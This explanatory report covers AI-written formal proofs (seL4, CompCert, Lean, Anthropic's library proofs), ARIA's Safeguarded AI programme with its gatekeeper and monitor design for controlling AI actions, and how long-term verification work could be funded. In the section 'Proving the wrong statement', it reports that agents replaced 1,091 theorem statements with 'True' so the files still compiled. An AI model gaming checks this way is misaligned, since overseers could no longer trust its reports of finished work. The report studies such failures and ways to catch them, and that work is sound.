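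Each library in OSS-Fuzz already has small test programs that pass generated inputs to it. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. It found hundreds of bugs that the generated inputs had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs, in libexpat, let certain data overflow a buffer.

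The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, some 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. No human team could have written this much, and hardly anyone will read it.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 specific entry points into the libraries and means that the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The program could still give the wrong answer. This property is much closer to what DARPA's researchers established about their quadcopter than to what NICTA proved about seL4. It also needs almost no specification, because one can require that a library never crash without explaining what it is for.

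Claude went further with one part of the Linux kernel, its zlib compression code, and proved that the code follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. This was possible because people had agreed on the standard decades earlier.

Cryptographic software is another area with good published standards. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write such software from scratch in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification. Its prover, GNATprove, finds most proofs automatically and completed 49,280 here. A blog post of the same title (2026) gives the size of the code as 77,700 lines. Some cryptographic routines have a full proof of correctness. For the rest, the proofs rule out only run-time errors, so the project's version of TLS 1.3 does not supply the handshake proof that Project Everest left unfinished. Philipp estimates that human supervision cost 20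 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand.

### What would seL4 cost now?

To make a rough estimate from that factor, suppose AI cut the work on seL4's proofs and tools by 20 to 40 times and changed nothing else.

| Part of the original seL4 project | Person-years to 2009 | With AI, on this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Reusable tools and libraries | 9 | 0.2–0.5 |
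| Writing the specifications | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refinement proofs | 11 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Total | 22.7 | 3.2–3.7 |

Three people could do this in a little over a year, well within an ordinary project grant. NICTA would not have needed to pay for an overrun, and its managers would have taken much less risk.

The estimate could be too low, because Philipp's factor comes mostly from proofs of weaker properties and leaves out the cost of computing. But agents now write code as well as proofs, so the 2.2 person-years should also fall. The half-year for specifications is the least reliable figure in the table. The seL4 team learned a great deal about the kernel from failed proofs and used it to correct the design. If agents attempt the proofs instead, people have to find another way to learn the same things.

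### Proving the wrong statement

When agents first audited the translation of CompCert into Lean, they found that other agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True". "True" is trivial to prove in Lean, so the translated files still compiled without errors. If nobody had compared them with the originals, the project could have announced a complete proof in which over a thousand theorems were meaningless.

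Wang and colleagues used about 59% of their recorded tokens to review and repair definitions and statements, more than twice as much as for the automatic proof stage. Some of this review was excessive, since the last problem with wide consequences turned up in the third of eleven broad rounds. Still, their agents had an easier task than the designers of a new kernel would, because a correct statement of every theorem already existed in Rocq. Those designers can compare their specification only with their own intentions.

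Agents can also help catch such mistakes. One translated theorem about floating-point numbers had lost two of its assumptions. The agents found a small counterexample, had Lean check it, and restored the assumptions. This works when a mistake makes a theorem false, but not when the theorem is true and doesn't state what was intended.

The cryptography company Succinct ran into that problem on a smaller project. Its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found no sign that the model had cheated. When a mistake in the definitions weakened a theorem, Claude proved the stronger version that the original paper claimed. The company still recommends writing the definitions and statements by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model, because it found most of the problems only after building a special review tool. Philipp likewise needed standard test cases, trials with other people's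 software and human review to find defects that the prover could not detect.

Seventeen years after the first seL4 proof, experts are still working out what the kernel's theorems should cover. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an "urgent need" at UNSW to clarify what the kernel must guarantee about timing and where its guarantees meet the programs that run on it. More computing power would not settle these questions, because they are partly about what users need. Ammann argues more generally in *Safeguarded AI* that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit.

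### Hardware models, old code and proof checkers

The hardware model is one of those assumptions. Anthropic's proofs concern a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't rule out a real chip behaving differently. Most servers and PCs use x86 processors, whose instruction set is much harder to describe. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program from start to finish as Linux runs it. Zellic, a security firm, built the framework using frontier AI models and expert guidance, and hopes to reuse it for other programs. Hardware modelling therefore seems to be getting cheaper, and one good hardware model can serve thousands of proofs, but each new kind of processor still needs a model that somebody has checked against the real chip.

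AI has made a bigger difference to old code, which had given the PikeOS and Hyper-V teams so much trouble. Claude verified the 123 libraries even though nobody had designed them for proof. So far this applies mainly to simple properties. For its new compiler optimisations, GPT-6-astra chose a design that was easy to prove, as a good human verifier would. It wrote one mechanism for copying code, proved it correct whatever copies the program used, and built two optimisations on it.

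All of these results depend on the proof checker, and AI has made that a more urgent concern. An agent that searches hard enough for a proof may find a bug in the checker instead. Lean's developers published reports on two sets of such bugs in August 2026. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that AI agents are very effective at finding them. (A "kernel" here is Lean's checking program and has nothing to do with operating systems.)

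The developers responded by supplying four more checkers, so that users can test a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of them and proved that it is consistent, meaning roughly that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory contains none. Claude did this under "heavy supervision" by Joachim Breitner, an expert at the organisation that develops Lean. The new checker goes through Lean's main mathematical library with about 30% fewer instructions than the official one. A separate translation into Rust guards against faults in Lean's own compiler. AI made this work necessary and did much of it, but Lean also had a permanent team that could notice the problem and respond within weeks.

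Most users of AI-written proofs do not yet take such precautions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. It explains that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before people rely on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically.

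### Keeping proofs up to date

Maintenance used to be a strong argument for keeping a team together. Adding one feature that changed less than 5% of seL4's code required about a person-year of proof repair. On its blog, the software company Tweag (2026) describes maintenance as one of the biggest burdens of formal proofs, because a small change to a data type can affect many of them. AI agents are well suited to such tedious work across many files.

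The best evidence again comes from CompCert. In 24 hours, GPT-6-astra produced 106 variants of the Lean compiler whose whole program and proof still passed. A human team would have needed far longer to keep the proof intact through so many changes. However, CompCert is a favourable case because its proofs depend on one another much less than seL4's do, and no comparable trial on seL4 has been published.

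For Anthropic's 180 million lines, it might be simplest to have the model write new proofs instead of repairing old ones. The proofs are about compiled code, which changes whenever a developer releases a new version of a library. Upkeep would then be mostly a computing bill, which someone would still have to pay for every release, plus a small team to run the system and investigate failures.

Cheap proofs can also create new maintenance work. There are now two versions of CompCert, and no theorem links them. Wang and colleagues compared the internal code that the two compilers produced for over 18,800 test programs and found no difference at any of nine stages. This is strong evidence that the versions they tested match, but someone will have to apply each later correction of the original to the new version too, or the two will diverge.

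### Two conclusions for a funder

One could conclude that multi-year funding for proofs is becoming obsolete. If three or four person-years would now be enough to verify a kernel like seL4, nobody needs an institute willing to wait five years. Funders also have a reason to delay, because AI is improving quickly. In February 2026 a specialist model could prove about half of a set of isolated seL4 theorems, and seven months later agents finished an entire compiler. Before a five-year grant for manual proof is half over, agents may be able to do the same work in a month. ARIA has already moved some of its money because AI advanced faster than it expected.

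The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has forecast that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips will be verified by 2027. How plausible this is depends on what counts as verified. CompCert met a demanding standard for compilers in 2009. Linux has no complete specification, so people would have to decide what millions of lines of code should do before anyone could prove it fully correct. A proof that Linux never crashes would be much easier to state. Even that is a big step from the 123 libraries, because a kernel handles many tasks on several processor cores at once, which was one reason the Hyper-V project failed.

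The other conclusion is that long funding is still necessary, but for specifications, trusted checkers and upkeep. CompCert's history supports this. Airlines got an aircraft computer with a qualified CompCert about 21 years after the project started, and the original proof took Leroy's team only the first four or five years. If AI had cut the proof to a few weeks, airlines would still have waited around 17 years. AI can presumably speed up the paperwork too, but regulators and customers set much of the pace.

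The seL4 community faces the same obstacle. According to the programme for seL4's 2026 summit, nobody invests in maturing the technology without a market, the market waits for regulators to require it, and regulators wait for it to mature. June Andronick got three requirements for formal verification accepted into a draft European standard for operating systems. The standard supports a new EU law on the security of digital products. The draft had not mentioned formal verification before, and the maker of a verified kernel would have had to supply weaker kinds of evidence as well. Andronick did this after many years with seL4, and a team formed for a six-week proof probably could not have done the same.

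Cheaper proofs may also increase the total amount of verification work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and predicts that coding agents will make it feasible for many more parts of AI infrastructure. Every new system needs its own specification and upkeep, even if the proof is nearly free.

The evidence so far supports the first conclusion about writing proofs, and funders should no longer plan as if that were the slow and expensive part. It supports the second conclusion about most of the work needed before and after the proof. But that work needs a smaller team than NICTA's, and the team required may keep getting smaller.

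The clearest test would be a new kernel with no earlier proof to copy. If a few people with AI agents can specify it, find its invariants and prove its C code correct within a normal grant, the case for long-term proof funding will be very weak. Finishing seL4's proofs would be a cheaper test. In October 2024 they covered 18 of 32 configurations, and the proof of seL4's new scheduler for 64-bit Arm was still unfinished in July 2026. If AI has made proofs cheap, even the small seL4 Foundation should soon be able to afford the rest. If the gaps remain for years, something other than proof-writing must be holding the work back.

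Evidence about specifications will take longer to collect, because outside experts would have to examine finished AI projects and count the theorems that turned out to mean less than their authors thought. If such errors are rare when agents write the specifications and other agents review them, much of the remaining argument for stable teams disappears. In two or three years, researchers will also be able to check how many of the proofs for the 123 libraries apply to the versions people then use, and who paid to keep them current.

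## What does ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme show about funding such work today?

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. The programme is part of provable AI safety, which seeks mathematical guarantees about AI systems or the software and hardware around them. ARIA first wanted to show that a computer could check an AI's actions against a model of the world before the AI carried them out. AI then advanced faster than the agency had expected, so it now pays mainly for tools that help AI agents write proofs and for security software that comes with proofs.

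### Checking actions before allowing them

David Dalrymple, the software engineer who launched the programme, had spent years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy. In May 2024 he and several colleagues described the general approach in the paper *Towards guaranteed safe AI*. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, lists the paper among the works behind it. The approach needs three things besides the AI.

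A world model is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world responds to the AI's actions. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, for example by limiting how much an action may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A proof certificate is evidence, which a computer can check efficiently, that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes. ARIA called the system built around these checks a gatekeeper.

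Suppose an AI controls a power grid. One kind of certificate is a function V that gives every possible state of the grid a number, never below zero, and gives at least 1 to every state that counts as a blackout. If the expected value of V never rises from one step to the next, so that

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(current state),

then the probability that the grid ever reaches a blackout is at most the value of V at the start. If V starts at 0.001, the chance is at most one in a thousand. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a supermartingale, and a team at the University of Birmingham is studying such certificates for ARIA.

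Finding V can be extremely hard, and for a complicated system people may have to train a neural network to find it. Checking a proposed V is much easier. Proof assistants also separate finding a proof from checking it. A complete system for the grid could also include a monitor and a simpler backup controller, with one certificate covering all the parts.

ARIA also hoped that successful demonstrations would help persuade people around the world that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

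### Can anyone specify the world?

The main objection is that the one-in-a-thousand figure describes the model, and the real grid may behave differently. The model might leave out a storm that brings down several lines at once, or an operator who ignores an alarm. Harm to people is even harder to define. The seL4 team could state what each kernel call should do, but nobody has a comparable definition of harmless advice from an AI.

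*Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) makes a similar case about ordinary software. Saxe argues that specifications never perfectly capture what people want from a program. Modern programs also belong to larger systems, spread across organisations that do not share their code, so he argues that nobody can verify the whole without "dangerous simplifications". Saxe is writing about security bugs, not gatekeepers. But if he is right about software, where people have at least written down every instruction, the problem must be worse for a power grid or a hospital.

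Ammann's 2026 account of the programme suggests a reply. A world model does not have to be exact. Where nobody knows the probability of an event, the model can include a range of probabilities or allow the event without assigning it a probability, and the proof must then hold in every case. During operation, a monitor can raise an alarm if something happens that the model does not allow. ARIA also funds social scientists to study how the people affected could decide together what harm is acceptable.

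These answers work fairly well for a narrow task, but each has a drawback. The more possibilities a model allows, the fewer actions anyone can prove safe. An AI that is allowed to do almost nothing is safe but useless, like a compiler that rejects every program. A monitor helps only if there is time to switch to the backup. People can settle through public discussion how many blackouts they will tolerate, but that will not give them a formula defining "harm" for an AI that talks to millions of people about anything they like.

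So for a power grid or a drug supply chain, the objection is mostly a reason to build the model carefully. It is much more serious for general-purpose AI, and the programme has not answered it. Ammann concedes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

### How ARIA divided the money

ARIA split the programme into theory, tools, machine learning and applications, and invited separate proposals for each. Innovate UK Business Connect's applicant notice, *ARIA*, gives the terms of the call for tools. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) gives the number of teams in the first phase of applications.

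| Part | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects, including one award of £682,000 | 15 still active in August 2026 |
| Tools | £14.2 million call, later increased | 3–6 teams planned, for 27 or 30 months, with a decision after 12 on whether to continue |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled November 2025 |
| Physical-world applications | Nine first-phase teams | Second phase cancelled |
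| Cybersecurity | £20 million call; £22 million for eight projects | Work runs to the end of November 2027 |

The theory money is spread thinly over many researchers. The University of Oxford reports the £682,000 award, which is for work on probability. Ammann's list of theory projects includes two independent researchers and people at more than a dozen universities. Together they were to write one dissertation-length definition of the mathematical languages that others would use to build world models and specifications.

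ARIA says it moved the £18 million to tools. That sum, the original £14.2 million and the £22 million for cybersecurity add up to £54.2 million, which leaves less than £5 million for everything else. This seems too little for 22 theory projects, nine application teams and the social scientists, so some of these sums probably overlap.

### Stopping the machine-learning part

The £18 million was for a non-profit organisation that would train AI to work with the gatekeeper, for instance by writing world models and finding certificates. ARIA planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and then give one of them the whole sum.

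ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications for the second step closed. In an interview published on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities that the £18 million was supposed to create.

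Dalrymple had told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody, but it had not occurred to him that he could cancel. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed. They called the chief executive, Ilan Gur, who agreed too.

Events have supported Dalrymple's forecast. Less than a year later, agents running on general-purpose models had moved the whole CompCert proof to Lean. A non-profit with £18 million would have had great trouble keeping up with companies that spend far more on each new model.

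### Giving up the gatekeeper

The next change affected the safety goal itself. ARIA cancelled the larger second phase of work on using AI with guarantees in the physical world. Nine teams had been preparing for this use. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA let all nine teams finish their first phase and considered extensions for a few.

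On the programme's web page, Ammann and colleagues explain that the gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general chat service. The plan assumed that the most dangerous models would not be openly available, which ARIA considered false by early 2026. A gatekeeper can stop a bad action only if the AI has to go through it, so it offers little protection if anyone can get an equally capable model elsewhere. In the May 2026 thesis, which sets out the programme's current aims, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

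ARIA dropped the machine-learning work because companies were going to do it anyway. It dropped the physical-world demonstrations because they no longer seemed likely to change how people used powerful AI. That judgement may well be correct, but no company was about to take over the demonstrations.

Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. She had helped run the programme since before its launch, so the teams working on theory and tools kept their contracts and had a director who already knew them. By contrast, the Data61 managers who closed the seL4 group had inherited it from another institution.

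The May 2026 thesis gives the tools a wider purpose. ARIA wants a system in which many AI agents can work on the same enormous proof at once, each on its own copy, and then combine the results. The database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof. Other tools would help people examine the specifications and assumptions, for example by showing them unusual cases. Some of the original programme continues in the theory teams, which are still working on ways to describe uncertain and physical systems.

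### Eight weeks at a time

In ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, published on 20 May 2026, Ammann and colleagues argue that software reached over a network is unusually well suited to proof, because an attacker can only send it data, and people can in principle describe everything it might do in response. They exclude attacks that trick employees, exploit bad configuration or tamper with suppliers. By the estimates they use, the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. This focus avoids much of the difficulty of specifying the world, though Saxe's point about systems that span several organisations still applies.

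Each award is worth about £2.5–3.5 million and typically pays for a team of two to four people. The teams work in eight-week sprints. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent group attacks it for a week, and in the last week the team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA. The agents needed about six weeks to move CompCert to Lean, so this schedule is more realistic than it would have been for the seL4 team in 2005.

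ARIA expects a team to budget an average of up to £200,000 a sprint for computing. A team that completes seven sprints could therefore spend £1.4 million on computing, about half of an average award.

One of ARIA's example targets is SSH, the program that administrators use to control servers remotely. A team could start by verifying the part that receives data from strangers and checks who they are, then add the part that handles several connections at once, and perhaps later replace the whole server. ARIA prefers targets whose early stages are useful by themselves, which makes the projects more like CompCert or Project Everest than seL4.

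ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. Teams may keep ownership of the software, but if they take no steps to use or sell it within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require an open release. Under a condition like this, Open Kernel Labs might not have owned seL4 for years without a product based on it.

ARIA originally planned to fund three to six teams with £20 million, but it chose eight projects and gave them £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. According to the Ammann team's summary, the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has kept the call open for more projects. Innovate UK Business Connect gives 31 October 2026 as the deadline for the autumn round, so a team chosen in that round and starting in January would have about 11 months.

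The larger number of teams may weaken the attack tests. ARIA set aside £2–3 million for one group of attackers, which it expected to work with three to five teams at a time. Unless ARIA has since hired more attackers, the group now has to cover eight teams. The attackers can watch each team's work during the six weeks of building, so they already know something about it when their week of testing begins. But DARPA's attackers had six weeks for each round of tests in HACMS, so a component that survives one week is not as well tested.

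### A familiar model from DARPA

ARIA's leadership helps explain the resemblance to HACMS. Kathleen Fisher, who created HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA* (Lewin, 2025) reports that between those two roles she directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which had more than 50 programmes. The thesis published three months after her arrival cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand determined attackers.

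Fisher probably did not start the change of direction, however. Gur was still in charge when ARIA stopped the machine-learning competition. Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as the next demonstration, and he mentioned HACMS too. Fisher's appointment had been announced by then, so she may have influenced him, but the reasons he gave in his interview are enough to explain the change without her.

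DARPA could leave the seL4 proof to other funders, but ARIA is trying to pay for the foundations and the demonstrations at the same time. Its cybersecurity teams have to show results every eight weeks, while the theory and tools teams have contracts of up to two and a half years. If the tools are late, the cybersecurity teams can use existing commercial AI and proof assistants. This protects their schedule, but they could then succeed without showing that ARIA's own tools are useful.

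### Was it right to change course?

Cancelling the £18 million award was a good decision, and few funders could have made it so quickly. Many would have chosen a winner because the competition was nearly over. The losses were small by comparison. ARIA lost what it had paid the first-phase teams, and the teams lost several months of work on their proposals.

If the leading models had improved six months later than they did, ARIA might already have signed a contract with the winner, and Dalrymple's change of mind would have been much more expensive. The tools contracts deal with this risk better, because ARIA can stop them after a year.

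The move to cybersecurity is harder to judge. It gives ARIA something to show by 2027, because a verified SSH server is a much clearer result than a new mathematical language for uncertainty. ARIA is under pressure to show results. Safeguarded AI accounts for about 15% of the £400 million that ARIA had committed by November 2025, whereas seL4 took 1–2% of NICTA's federal money. Lewin writes that ARIA now has to show it can bring about the transformation its founders promised, and Fisher said on her appointment that she would concentrate on turning science into practical results.

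But ARIA's argument against the machine-learning award may also apply here. In October 2026, Anthropic's security researchers published their proofs about 123 software libraries for much the same reason as ARIA had given, that AI had become so good at finding and exploiting bugs that the usual defences were no longer enough. AI companies have money, models and a strong commercial interest in secure software. If they continue this work, some of ARIA's eight teams may be doing work that would have happened anyway.

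ARIA can fairly reply that Anthropic mostly proved that programs do not crash, while ARIA's teams must also prove the security properties that matter for each component, face outside attackers and find users. The eight-week sprints also let ARIA drop a target as soon as a company reaches it first. These arguments justify the eight projects as a group better than they justify each one, and the end of each sprint is the right time to check whether they still hold.

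Meanwhile, the original goal has lost most of its demonstration funding. Containing AI agents is a safety problem, but a secure container limits what an agent can reach without showing that its permitted actions are harmless, which was the gatekeeper's purpose. Ammann raises the possibility of another call for applications in 2027, perhaps in engineering or decision support. The programme ends that December, so unless ARIA extended it, there would be time for a short trial at most.

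A funder that wanted to support only what companies neglect might have kept one or two of the physical-world teams for a second phase. The supply-chain and energy projects had a limited domain, people who understood it, and a kind of harm they could describe. They would have tested whether a world model can be good enough to rely on, a question the cybersecurity projects mostly avoid. Even a failure would have been informative, and at £2–3 million each, they would have cost a small part of the budget.

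### Who looks after the tools?

ARIA expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends, which they can do only if the tools still work. In May 2026 Ammann listed the programme's open questions, which included who would maintain and document the tools, set standards and bring in new contributors.

Dalrymple has suggested that AI companies have a reason to help maintain the open-source tools. He thinks they will want to train their models on difficult proof tasks, and the tools could supply those tasks and check the answers. But a company can do this with a private copy and has no obligation to repair the public one. The cybersecurity teams might maintain the tools if their products depend on them, though ARIA has left those teams free to use other tools.

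Lewin reports that the government has promised ARIA £1.22 billion between 2027 and 2030, so it could afford a small permanent team to maintain the tools. But paying for upkeep is an odd fit for an agency whose purpose is to start things, and ARIA has about a year to decide whether to do so before the present contracts run out.

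## What funding structures would long-horizon provable AI safety work need?

NICTA's managers could wait more than four years for the seL4 proof because a correct kernel meant much the same thing in 2009 as it had in 2005. Provable AI safety has no fixed goal like this. ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition before choosing a winner because commercial models had overtaken the plan, and a funder who makes a ten-year promise today should expect this to happen again. But some of the people doing the work still need years of steady pay, so a sensible funder would employ them on long contracts while committing to each project for only a short period. This is difficult to arrange, and almost no current fund does it.

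### Which parts resemble a kernel proof?

The software and hardware around an AI model are the closest match to seL4. An AI agent, for example, acts by sending requests to an ordinary program, which then opens the file or makes the payment. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes proofs that this program carries out only the requests its specification allows, so the guarantee does not depend on how the model behaves. Engineers can write the specification because every request has a fixed format.

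These proofs cover only what passes through the program in that format. Rules that let a model send text to a user cannot separate good advice from dangerous advice. The paper's other exclusions are familiar from seL4. The proof covers a mathematical model of the program, not the Python code that runs, and it leaves out timing and hardware. In one experiment, a proof passed every automatic check even though nothing monitored the safety-relevant behaviour when the program ran.

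A funder could pay for this work much as earlier funders paid for verified kernels, but for a shorter time. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that language models suit proof-writing because the contents of a proof hardly matter once its statement is right.

Guarantees about a model's own behaviour are a different problem, because researchers have not agreed on what the theorem should state. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) suggests that "a formal definition of harm" and one of causation could yield a specification, but philosophers have long argued about both. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

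One compromise on the same list is to extract an algorithm that a model has learned and rewrite it as verified code. Its example is a physicist, who could usually program a method they had discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method by which they recognise their mother. The approach would therefore work for part of what a model can do, and nobody knows how large that part is.

A funder can name a deliverable and a date for containment software, but a team trying to prove something about model behaviour might spend its first three years finding out what to prove and then conclude that no useful theorem exists. There may also be little time for such work. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for safety research, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, then known as Open Philanthropy, expected record-breaking AI systems to appear weeks or months apart and noted that many researchers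 expected human-level AI within a decade. A ten-year grant made that year to prepare for human-level AI might therefore end after it had arrived.

### Choosing the problem, then testing it

Nobody could write a convincing grant proposal today for a proof that a general-purpose model is harmless, because the proposal would have to state the theorem, and there is no usable definition of harm yet. Researchers who already have a salary are better placed to look for one. Leroy tried out a toy language in his spare time before CompCert was a project, and a researcher trying to define harm may need years of that freedom.

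A survey by Myers and Tham (2023), *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, gives this idea modest support. They asked professors at large American universities how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on untenured professors. A realistic change in a grant's size or length, of 15–30%, altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Long grants therefore seem more useful to researchers who already have permanent posts, and are a poor substitute for those posts.

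An endowment can pay for such posts indefinitely. If a university spends 4% of its endowment each year, a post that costs $139,000 a year (seL4's rate, which is now low) needs about $3.5 million. In 2021 the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre devoted to the proof assistant Lean, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). If invested and spent at 4% a year, that gift would fund five such posts permanently.

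Permanent posts fail quietly. Someone with an endowed post could spend twenty years on a hopeless definition of harm.

A funder can pay for a pilot before committing millions to a team. NICTA used its pilot to find out whether kernel programmers and proof specialists could work together. Now that AI has made proofs cheaper, a pilot in AI safety should mostly test the specification. For example, two groups could separately write down what an AI agent may do in a hospital's booking system, and a third could look for harmful actions that both versions allow. Six people could do this in six months for about $420,000 at seL4's rate. If the third group still found such actions after several rounds of repairs, the funder would learn that the project was not ready.

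A pilot that tests only the easy part of the work can mislead a funder. Leroy's 2006 result covered the back end of the compiler, and formalizing the meaning of C turned out to be much harder. A successful pilot is also of little use if nobody has set aside money for the next stage.

### A core team with its own budget

Block funding kept the seL4 team together for years, but Data61 could disband it in 2021 because the same managers controlled its funding and its jobs. A safer arrangement gives the core team a budget that no larger institution can reassign.

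The focused research organisation (FRO), a recent attempt at this, is a non-profit with its own staff, a technical goal and a limited lifespan, funded mainly by philanthropy. The head of Convergent Research, an American non-profit, told the Federation of American Scientists that it has launched ten FROs. He also welcomed a US National Science Foundation plan to support independent laboratories. By July 2025 Convergent had raised almost $400 million from more than 30 donors, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*.

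The most relevant example is the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. For several years, Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich, then a student, were the only people contributing code to it. They founded the organisation in mid-2023 with gifts that included $5 million from Simons Foundation International. *Report from the FRO* (Breitner, 2025) lists about twenty team members as of October 2025.

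At seL4's cost per person-year, a team of twenty costs about $2.8 million a year, so a $5 million gift would last less than two years. The Lean FRO has therefore had to keep raising money during its five-year life. Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave it $5 million in July 2025, and another $5 million to Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. In July 2026 Amazon announced "substantial, long-term financial support". Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* calls this the largest donation in the Lean FRO's history. Amazon did not publish the sum, but it must be more than $5 million.

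The arrangement has worked for Lean. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that users had begun to expect a better product than a research project could provide, and that it would be "impossible to run" without the money. Amazon's managers also gave a good reason for not keeping the work inside the company: customers, auditors and regulators can inspect a tool that a community governs, and people trust a proof more readily when they can examine the tools behind it.

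However, the Lean FRO will disband when the five years end in mid-2028. It plans to become a foundation like those behind the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system, so its staff will depend on what members choose to pay. It also depends heavily on Amazon, which is its largest donor and de Moura's employer. Companies can also hire its staff despite the five-year budget. On 29 October 2026, Ullrich (2026) announced that he had joined a start-up called &Truth while keeping his role at the Lean FRO.

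A similar organisation could suit provable AI safety projects whose product people can describe in advance, such as a verified container for AI agents or a checked model of a new processor. It would not suit the search for a definition of harm, because after five years there might be nothing for a foundation to look after.

### Demonstrations, upkeep and gaps

Programme contracts like DARPA's suit containment software, because attackers can test it every few weeks. ARIA's cybersecurity teams already work this way. Contracts suit guarantees about a model's behaviour less well, because attackers who fail to provoke a harmful answer in six weeks have learned little about the questions they did not ask. A deadline also gives the team a reason to choose a specification it can meet in time over a more important one.

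A licence can fund upkeep when the customer needs something that only the seller can supply. AbsInt can charge for CompCert because customers such as MTU need evidence for a regulator. AI companies would have the same reason to pay if regulators or insurers gave them credit for proofs. But a licence would discourage outsiders from checking and improving the work, which is a serious drawback for safety tools.

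A foundation keeps the tools open to everyone, but its members can use them without paying. The AI company Harmonic calls Lean "the backbone of our mission" in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*, but its $300,000 gift would pay for about two person-years of work at seL4's cost per person-year. Companies might give even less for a specification meant to restrict what their products do.

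The evidence is strongest for bridging funding. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used American tax records to follow staff in laboratories funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They looked only at grants that the NIH renewed, and in over 20% of these cases the new money arrived more than 30 days late. When this happened to a laboratory with only one such grant, its staff became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. Around half of those people seem to have left the country, and most published less afterwards.

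Staff in laboratories with more than one of these grants suffered no measurable harm. Tham and colleagues also found that gaps of over 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, so most of the harm happens early. Bridging money must therefore already be set aside when a grant ends. UNSW made its offer to the seL4 team within about two weeks, very fast for a university, but many people had already accepted other jobs. Proof engineers can probably find work more easily than biologists, so a gap may harm a verification team even more.

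If a team has no realistic prospect of another grant, bridging money only delays its closure by a year. Reserves also need legal protection. Heiser says CSIRO took his team's savings as soon as the team joined.

### What funders offer now

Much of the current money for provable AI safety work comes as project grants of three years or less. Besides ARIA's programme, the British government supports the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. The project funds AI alignment in general, and only a small part of it concerns proofs. The institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, a success rate of about 7%. The awards totalled £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 each, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total.

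The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which said a second round was due to open. A later notice, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, says a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Grants of £50,000 to £1 million are about the right size for pilots, but a team that finished a promising pilot this year could not count on a second round to pay for the next stage.

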